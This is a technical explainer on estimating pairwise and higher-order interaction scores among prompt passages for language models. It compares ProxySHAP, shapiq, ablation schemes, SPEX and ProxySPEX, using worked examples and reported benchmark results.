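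Fumagalli, Witter and Musco tested the method on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, using up to 20,000 calls. Without paired sampling, adding pairs improved the Shapley value estimates, and adding triples improved them further once the budget was large enough. With paired sampling, only adding triples improved the estimates. The improvement was modest in games with 60 or more players, where the budget allowed only a few triples. For 20 passages, including all 1,140 triples would raise the number of coefficients from 211 to 1,351.

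They also recommend drawing subsets in proportion to leverage scores, which measure how much each subset can affect the fit. The number of model calls needed for a nearly optimal fit is then roughly proportional to the number of coefficients. For a linear surrogate, this means drawing every subset size equally often. They recommend the same for surrogates with interactions, because adding interactions changed the leverage scores little.

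### ProxySHAP: reading the scores from a cheap model

A second-order surrogate can't represent an interaction among three passages, and adding a term for every triple takes many more model calls. ProxySHAP, the method from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, replaces the surrogate with a more flexible proxy, usually a collection of decision trees.

1. Run the model on a sample of subsets.
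2. Train the trees to predict v(S) from which passages are present.
3. Compute the exact interaction scores of the trees.
4. Optionally, use SHAP-IQ's formula on the same sample to estimate the interactions in the residual, v minus the trees' prediction, and add them.

The third step takes no model calls. In a decision tree, each prompt follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A leaf's prediction applies only if certain passages are present and certain others are absent, so its interaction scores have a simple formula. Adding up the leaves' scores gives the scores for the whole tree.

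For the prompt in which the model can answer from C alone or from A and B together, a tree could first check whether C is present and predict 1 if it is. If C is absent, the tree would check for A and then B, and predict 1 only if both are present. The leaf for C being present involves only C, so it has no pair interactions. The leaf for A and B being present without C has Möbius coefficients of 1 for the pair A and B and −1 for the triple. Its SII scores are therefore 1/2 for A and B and −1/2 for each of the other pairs, which are the exact scores for this prompt.

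Two passages that never appear on the same path in any tree get a score of zero. This keeps the list of scores short, but the trees can miss an interaction if few of the sampled prompts reveal it.

The proxy can also be a second-order polynomial. Because it has no terms for groups larger than two, each pair has the same effect whichever other passages are present, so SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the same pair scores. When the true scores differ between indices, as they do for ten copies of a fact, only the residual correction can restore the difference.

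Whether the correction helps depends on the size of the game and the budget. With m calls, the paper's upper bound on the variance of this estimator is proportional to log(n)/m for single scores, n/m for pairs and n²/m for triples. The bound is also proportional to the square of the largest value in the game. A good proxy leaves small residuals, so applying SHAP-IQ to them adds much less noise than applying it to v itself.

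ProxySHAP uses the same model calls to train the proxy and to correct it, so the variance bound doesn't strictly apply, although the paper found that reusing the calls improved the results substantially. If the trees reproduced every sampled value exactly, the residuals would all be zero and the correction would do nothing, no matter how wrong the trees were about other subsets.

The paper tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, usually with 30 predictions from each. It measured the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true scores. Reporting zero for every pair would give an error of 1. ProxySHAP had the lowest error at both small and large budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. The previous best methods were ProxySPEX for small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones.

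For pairs, the correction reduced the error more as the budget grew, but the benefit shrank as the number of players increased. The paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 players. In larger games, the correction needs far more than n calls to help, and in the paper's medium-sized games it helped only above 10,000 calls. On one dataset with many players, it made the estimates worse. The correction is therefore probably a good choice for 20 passages, but not for a hundred passages with a budget of a few thousand calls.

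For many of the tabular datasets, the model was itself a collection of trees, which may favour a tree proxy. The paper acknowledges this and reports that the advantage persisted for other models, including language and image models. The polynomial proxy was often competitive and sometimes better, so the trees aren't always responsible for the gain. Tuning the trees' settings lowered the error further but took considerable extra computation.

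### A run with shapiq

The shapiq package, as Muschalik and colleagues described it in 2024, separates the game from the method that estimates its scores. A game is an object that returns v(S) for any subset S. An approximator takes a game, an index and a budget, and returns the estimated scores. For small games, shapiq can evaluate every subset and calculate 18 indices and related quantities exactly.

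The package also has explainers, which set up the game automatically, but the 2024 version offers them only for tabular data and tree-based models. To score passages in a prompt, the analyst has to write the game.

1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the response.
2. Write a function that takes a row of zeros and ones, builds the prompt from the passages marked 1, and returns the log-probability of the saved response. Store each result so that no subset runs twice.
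3. Define a shapiq game that calls this function, and subtract the value of the empty prompt.
4. With up to about ten passages, use the exact computer. With more, choose an approximator that supports the index, and set the budget.
5. Repeat the estimate with a different random sample, and treat pairs whose scores change sign as undetermined.
6. Run some new ablations, and compare their values with those that the scores predict.

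The last step tests the scores as a surrogate for v, so it suits Faith-Shap best. Even exact SII scores would fail it, because they don't add up to v. If Faith-Shap scores predict poorly, the sample may have been too small, or larger groups may interact. If more calls improve the prediction, the sample was too small.

Muschalik and colleagues also provide games with values already computed for every subset, so researchers can test new estimators without running the models again. In their comparison, the best estimator depended on the application, which is consistent with SHAP-IQ beating regression on the artificial game. Trying two estimators on the same stored calls takes little extra computation.

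### Removing passages one and two at a time

The cheapest systematic method uses no random sampling. The analyst runs the full prompt, every prompt that lacks one passage and every prompt that lacks two. For 20 passages, this takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 calls and gives the exact pair effect of every pair when all the other passages are present:

v(all) − v(all but i) − v(all but j) + v(all but i and j).

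This is the right measurement for a user who plans to delete at most two passages. It also detects redundancy between two passages, which gives a pair effect of −1.

The method fails when the context contains three copies of the same fact. Removing any two leaves the third, so v stays at 1 and the pair effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The leave-one-out scores are also 0, so the three copies look like irrelevant passages, although removing all of them loses the answer. Testing every triple would reveal this but would take another 1,140 calls, and it would still miss a fact with four copies.

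The analyst can also start from the empty prompt and run the model on no passages, each passage alone and each pair alone. The pair effect of two copies is then −1, however many other copies the full prompt contains. But this method misses the interaction when three passages are all necessary, because no pair of them produces the answer and every pair effect is 0. The table compares both methods with SII in a prompt where the other passages are irrelevant.

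| Relevant passages | Pair | Removed from the full prompt | Added to the empty prompt | SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two copies, either enough | the copies | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| three copies, any one enough | two copies | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| three passages, all necessary | any two | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| bridge B and any one of three copies | B and a copy | 0 | +1 | +1/3 |
| bridge B and any one of three copies | two copies | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |

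Running both sets takes 422 calls for 20 passages. The added prompts are short, so the token count without caching rises only from 1.9 to 2.1 million. Together the two sets detect the interactions in the first four rows, but neither detects the redundancy in the last. Two copies overlap there only if B is present and the third copy is absent, and neither set contains all four prompts needed to measure that overlap.

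Random subsets do include such backgrounds, but a score of −1/6 is about as large as SHAP-IQ's typical error after 1,000 draws in the earlier example. If the analyst suspects that the three passages repeat each other, for instance because their wording is similar, one more model call with all three removed shows whether the answer depends on them.

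## Finding interactions among hundreds of passages

A prompt with 1,000 passages has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Two algorithms avoid listing all these groups by assuming that only a few matter and searching for those. SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for about 1,000 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds a second assumption to reduce the number of model calls. Both algorithms describe v by its Fourier coefficients instead of its Möbius coefficients.

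### The Fourier form

A Möbius coefficient measures what a group adds to an empty prompt. The Fourier coefficient of a group R compares the prompts that contain an even number of R's members with the prompts that contain an odd number:

F(R) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ R| v(S),

where the sum runs over all subsets S. Adding up the coefficients with the same signs gives back v:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ R| F(R),

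where the sum runs over all groups R, including the empty one. The table shows both forms for the two-passage prompts about the Orla pump.

| Group | Möbius, either suffices | Fourier, either suffices | Möbius, both necessary | Fourier, both necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| B | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| A and B | −1 | −1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The coefficient of the empty group is the average of v over all prompts. A helpful passage has a negative coefficient because its term changes sign when the passage is present. When both passages in a pair are present, the two sign changes cancel, so a negative coefficient means overlap and a positive one means synergy, as usual. If both passages are necessary, the terms sum to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 for the full prompt and 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for A alone.

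Measurement errors affect Fourier coefficients less than Möbius coefficients. The Möbius coefficient of a group of five passages adds and subtracts 32 values of v, so independent errors with a standard deviation of σ grow to about 5.7σ. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so the errors shrink. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise. The Fourier form also makes it easy to shorten a surrogate. Dropping a term raises the mean squared error over all subsets by exactly the square of its coefficient, so the best surrogate with 100 terms keeps those whose coefficients have the largest absolute values.

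An analyst can convert the coefficients into any of the interaction indices. For pairs, the Banzhaf interaction score is 4F(i, j), and

SII(i, j) = 4 Σ F(R) / (|R| − 1),

where the sum runs over the groups R that contain i and j and have an even number of members. For three jointly necessary passages, each pair has a coefficient of 1/8 and belongs to no larger even group, so its SII score is 1/2, as before. The appendix of *ProxySPEX* gives the Banzhaf conversion factor as −2 for groups of every size, but the derivation by Kang and colleagues gives (−2)^|R|, which is 4 for a pair. An analyst who used −2 would mistake redundancy for synergy.

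### How SPEX finds the groups

SPEX fixes all its ablations before the first model call. With the paper's main settings and 1,000 passages, it works as follows.

1. Connect each passage at random to some of eight switches. For each of the 256 settings of the switches, keep the passages that have an odd number of their switches on, and run the model.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 results. This gives 256 sums, and the coefficient of every group goes into exactly one of them.
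3. Choose a set of passages and repeat the 256 runs with those passages flipped, so that the present ones are absent and the absent ones present. Do this for 55 different sets.
4. For each sum, use the 55 changes or non-changes of sign to work out which group it contains.
5. Repeat everything with two other random wirings. Whenever a group turns up, subtract its coefficient from the sums it belongs to, and look again.

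This takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 calls, since each wiring needs one unflipped round and 55 flipped ones.

The second step helps only if few groups matter. Any two groups have a 1/256 chance of falling into the same sum. With a few dozen important groups, most don't share a sum with another important group, but a thousand would be too mixed to separate. The subtraction in the last step separates some of the remaining mixtures, because two groups that share a sum in one wiring rarely share one in the next.

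Flipping passages then identifies the group. The sum changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the group's members, and otherwise stays the same. With 1,000 passages, flipping one at a time would take 1,000 rounds. SPEX needs 55 rounds to identify a group of five. There are more than 8 trillion such groups, and each round has two possible outcomes, so telling them all apart takes at least 43 rounds. SPEX uses BCH codes, which engineers designed to correct errors in transmitted data, to choose which passages to flip in each round.

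Error correction is necessary because the small coefficients of other groups in the same sum can produce wrong answers. The basic decoder is certain to succeed if the number of wrong answers plus the group's size is at most five, so it can tolerate three wrong answers for a pair but none for a group of five. A refined version that also uses how clear each answer is can sometimes correct more.

### How ProxySPEX saves calls

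SPEX treats every group as equally likely to matter. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. To measure this, they took the groups with the k largest coefficients, removed one member at a time from each, and calculated the share of the resulting smaller groups that were also in the top k. The average share, called the direct subset rate, stayed above 80 per cent for various values of k, both for words in film reviews and for words and image patches in captioned pictures. A stricter measure, which requires every subset of a group to be in the top k, fell somewhat as k grew.

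ProxySPEX uses this hierarchy in four steps.

1. Run the model on random subsets, with every subset equally likely.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.
4. Fit the kept coefficients again by regression on the same ablations, if cross-validation shows that this predicts better.

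A decision tree first splits on the passage that reduces the error most, then splits each branch on the next best passage within it. It therefore finds a pair through one of its members, without testing every pair. In the reviews and captions, about 200 coefficients predicted v as well as the full list of coefficients from the trees.

The third step is exact and requires no model calls. At each split, averaging the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients of groups without the splitting passage. Subtracting the present branch's coefficients from the absent branch's and halving the result gives the coefficients of the same groups with that passage added. Suppose a tree for two jointly necessary passages splits on A and predicts 0 if A is absent. If A is present, it splits on B and predicts 1 only if B is also present. The branch where A is present has a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient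 of −1/2 for B. Combining it with the zero branch gives 1/4 for the constant, −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 for the pair, which match the values in the table above.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n calls, a range they took from signal-processing results that don't strictly apply here. The next table compares this range with SPEX at its main settings.

| Passages | Coefficients with all pairs | SPEX calls | ProxySPEX calls |
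|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 21,504 | 173 to 692 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 31,488 | 1,329 to 5,315 |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 43,008 | 19,932 to 79,726 |

SPEX has smaller settings, down to 1,968 calls for 100 passages, but they recover fewer groups. At 100 passages, the main setting takes six times as many calls as there are pair coefficients. A regression on pairs would need fewer calls, so the advantage of SPEX at this length is that it can find groups of three to five passages. SPEX needs fewer calls than there are pairs only in much longer prompts. The number of calls ProxySPEX needs grows a little faster than the number of passages, so its reduction in calls relative to SPEX at 100 passages is not a reliable guide to the reduction at 1,000.

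### What the tests on sentences found

Of the datasets in the two papers, only HotpotQA resembles a prompt made of passages. It is a public set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and human annotators have marked the sentences that each answer needs. Kang and colleagues took 100 of these questions and treated each sentence as a unit. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, replaced removed sentences with a token for unknown text, and measured the average log-probability per token of the original response. Only sentences were units, so the article titles, which have their own line in the prompt, apparently stayed in place. A title can supply the name that links two facts, so keeping the titles may have weakened some interactions.

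The table shows the share of the variance in v that each surrogate explained over 10,000 new random ablations per question, averaged over questions. A negative number means that always predicting the average of v would have been more accurate. The single-sentence column shows the best of Shapley values, Banzhaf values and LIME, which fits a linear surrogate with more weight on nearly complete prompts.

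| Sentences | SPEX | Best single-sentence scores | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Faith-Banzhaf, largest groups run | Faith-Shap, pairs | Faith-Shap, largest groups run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.84 | −19.14 | 0.73 |
| 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | −2.28 | 0.40 |
| 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not run | not run | not run | not run |

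Interactions clearly matter in these prompts, because every SPEX surrogate predicts better than the best surrogate that uses only single-sentence effects. But between 16 and 63 sentences, a Faith-Banzhaf regression that lists every pair or triple predicts slightly better than SPEX. The large gap at 8 to 15 sentences isn't evidence that SPEX needs few calls, because a prompt of 11 sentences has only 2,048 subsets and the planned number of calls was 16,128.

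Faith-Shap scores low partly because this test favours Faith-Banzhaf. Faith-Shap has to match the value for the empty prompt exactly, so an extreme value there could make its predictions for other prompts inaccurate. A few questions where this happens would be enough to produce an average of −19.

For prompts of 64 to 127 sentences, the SPEX surrogates had 73 terms on average and explained 63 per cent of the variance in v. If each response had depended only on one strictly jointly necessary pair, a constant and three other terms would have explained all of it. Since the log-probability of a fixed response involves no random sampling, most of the remaining 37 per cent is probably structure that SPEX missed, such as many small interactions.

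In the removal test, each method picked the r sentences whose joint removal it predicted would change v most, and Kang and colleagues measured the actual change. SPEX did better than all other methods on prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, and better than the single-sentence methods on longer ones. The removal test is more useful for someone who wants to know what the answer depends on, because the surrogate must find a set of sentences that jointly affect the answer.

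They also scored each method's ten most important groups by the share of each group's members that annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of calls, and came close to its best result with few calls. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the most important group of three was exactly the three marked sentences. The test shows that SPEX finds relevant evidence, but a group of two marked sentences gets full credit even if the answer also needs a third. The marks also don't record which sentences repeat each other, so the test can't confirm the sign of an interaction.

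Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences each. The main text gives the model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the appendix gives the 3B model of the earlier study. They compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a lasso that scores single sentences, using 1,000 new ablations per question. ProxySPEX predicted v better than the lasso, and the gap widened with more calls because the lasso stopped improving. The advantage averaged roughly 15 to 25 per cent across all the datasets. With the largest budget, removing the sentences ProxySPEX chose also changed the output more than removing those the lasso chose. SPEX did not beat the lasso in this test, because the budget was too small for it.

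### What the tests on words found

The claims about hundreds or thousands of inputs come from experiments that used words as inputs, rather than passages. Kang and colleagues used 160 film reviews, which the classifier DistilBERT rated as positive or negative, and 100 paragraphs from DROP, a set of questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a text. The table shows the variance explained for some of the lengths.

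| Text | Words | SPEX | Best single-word scores | Faith-Shap, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not run |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not run |

The SPEX surrogates had 370 terms on average for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. A 1,500-word review is unlikely to contain fewer interactions than a ten-word one, so SPEX probably detects a smaller fraction of them as the text gets longer, which also fits the lower share of explained variance. A short list of terms is therefore weak evidence that few interactions exist, especially since SPEX has just 768 sums in which to find them.

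Butler and colleagues measured ProxySPEX's tenfold saving on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on the captioned pictures. Including the time to fit the surrogate, the speed-up was about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the pictures. The team also measured the hierarchy of coefficients only on these two tasks, after running SPEX until it explained more than 90 per cent of the variance. In the earlier study, SPEX did not reach that level on HotpotQA at any length. Whether interactions among passages are as hierarchical as those among words remains to be measured.

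*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested an interaction by changing the text. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92 per cent of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a group of four words consisting of both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This supports the larger group, although changing four words is more likely to alter the answer than changing two. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would have been a useful control.

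### Many copies of one fact

Both algorithms require v to have few large Fourier coefficients, and this condition fails when passages repeat a fact. If any one of m copies is enough to produce the answer, then every nonempty subset of the copies has a coefficient of −1/2^m.

| Copies | Groups with a coefficient | Size of each coefficient | Random subsets without any copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 25% |
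| 3 | 7 | 1/8 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 31 | 1/32 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |

With ten copies, no short list of terms can describe v. A surrogate that keeps 200 of the 1,023 terms explains about a fifth of the variance, and 386 of the terms involve more than five passages, which is more than SPEX is designed to decode. Ten jointly necessary passages cause the same problem. Only one of their Möbius coefficients is nonzero, but all 1,024 of their Fourier coefficients are ±1/1,024. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when v is not sparse.

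The usual test of a surrogate may not reveal this failure. In the earlier prompt, the model needs the bridge passage B and any one of ten copies of the maker's location. B then has a coefficient of about −1/2, and each of the other 2,046 groups has a coefficient of magnitude 1/2,048. A surrogate with only a constant and a term for B explains 99.8 per cent of the variance over random ablations, because only about five in 5,000 of them remove all ten copies. A user who relied on this surrogate would keep B, delete all ten copies and lose the answer.

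Butler and colleagues also derive a conversion to "or" interactions, in which a set of redundant passages has a single coefficient, for the whole set. This would be the natural way to display copies of a passage, but for ten copies, the conversion depends on the Fourier coefficient of the full group of ten, which neither algorithm is likely to recover.

A simpler remedy is to merge passages that state the same fact before choosing the ablations. In the example, this leaves B and one merged passage. The two are jointly necessary and have three coefficients of 1/4 besides the constant. Software can find close copies by comparing the texts, without calling the model, but it may miss paraphrases.

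How often real prompts behave like this depends on how models respond to repetition. Koopman cites earlier studies in which repeating a passage word for word made no significant difference to whether the answer was correct, but changed which passage got the credit. That is consistent with v reaching its full value with one copy. If further copies kept raising the support by similar amounts, most of the weight would be on the single-passage coefficients, and both algorithms would work well. Koopman's own experiments hold the relevant content fixed and vary how often it recurs, as exact copies, as paraphrases or in documents from different sources. Prompts built that way would be a good test for SPEX and ProxySPEX.

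### When single passages show no effect

ProxySPEX finds a pair through the effect of one of its members. This works even when two passages, A and B, are both necessary and neither helps alone, because a Fourier coefficient averages over all prompts, including those that contain the other passage. A adds 1 when B is present and 0 when B is absent, so its average effect is 1/2 and its coefficient is −1/4, the same magnitude as the pair's.

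More generally, if adding A never lowers v, no group containing A has a coefficient larger in absolute value than A's own. A's own coefficient is, up to sign, half the average of A's effect over all backgrounds. The coefficient of a larger group containing A is, up to sign, half the same average with some of the effects counted as negative. Since none of the effects is negative to begin with, switching some signs cannot increase the average's absolute value.

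The single effects can vanish only if a passage helps in some prompts and hurts in others. Suppose a question mentions that the Orla pump was made in Tarnby in 2018 and asks where it is made now. According to passage A, the maker swapped the production sites of the Orla pump and another pump in 2019. According to passage B, it swapped them again in 2021. With neither passage or with both, the model answers "Tarnby" (v = 1), and with only one it names the other town (v = 0). The coefficients of A and B are then zero, while the pair has a coefficient of 1/2. Splitting on A alone doesn't improve a tree, so in a prompt with a hundred passages the tree would find the pair only by chance. SPEX doesn't depend on single effects and could find the pair directly.

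Butler and colleagues tested an extreme case with artificial functions. Boosted trees predicted v far better than a lasso, a random forest or a neural network when v consisted of ten random groups of five and all the smaller groups inside them, but they did poorly when v contained only the ten groups of five.

A gap in the hierarchy isn't always a problem for the trees. If any two of three passages are enough, each passage has a coefficient of −1/4, every pair has zero and the triple has 1/4, so the pairs that should lead to the triple are missing. But a tree can still split on one passage. Either of the other two is enough when that passage is present, and both are necessary when it is absent, so the tree can keep splitting in both branches. The trees need some passage to have an effect at each step, which the direct subset rate doesn't measure.

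### A comparison by another group

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, a different group tested ProxySHAP against ProxySPEX, and ProxySPEX did well at small budgets, which supports the use of trees. But the paper objects that a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d Fourier coefficients, so ProxySPEX has to discard terms, which makes it less accurate. ProxySPEX also lacks ProxySHAP's correction for the difference between the trees and v.

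Neither this comparison nor the original experiments show whether ProxySPEX is the best choice for about a hundred passages. Butler and colleagues left out Faith-Shap and the other interaction indices at that size because listing every interaction would take too much computation. That is true for interactions among large groups, but 100 passages have only 4,950 pairs. Kang and colleagues suggest fitting a lasso directly to the Fourier terms when the number of passages and the size of the groups are small enough, and report that it typically predicts v better than the usual regressions for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. An analyst with a hundred passages can fit this lasso to the ablations already collected for ProxySPEX and compare the two methods on new prompts, including some with whole sets of similar passages removed.
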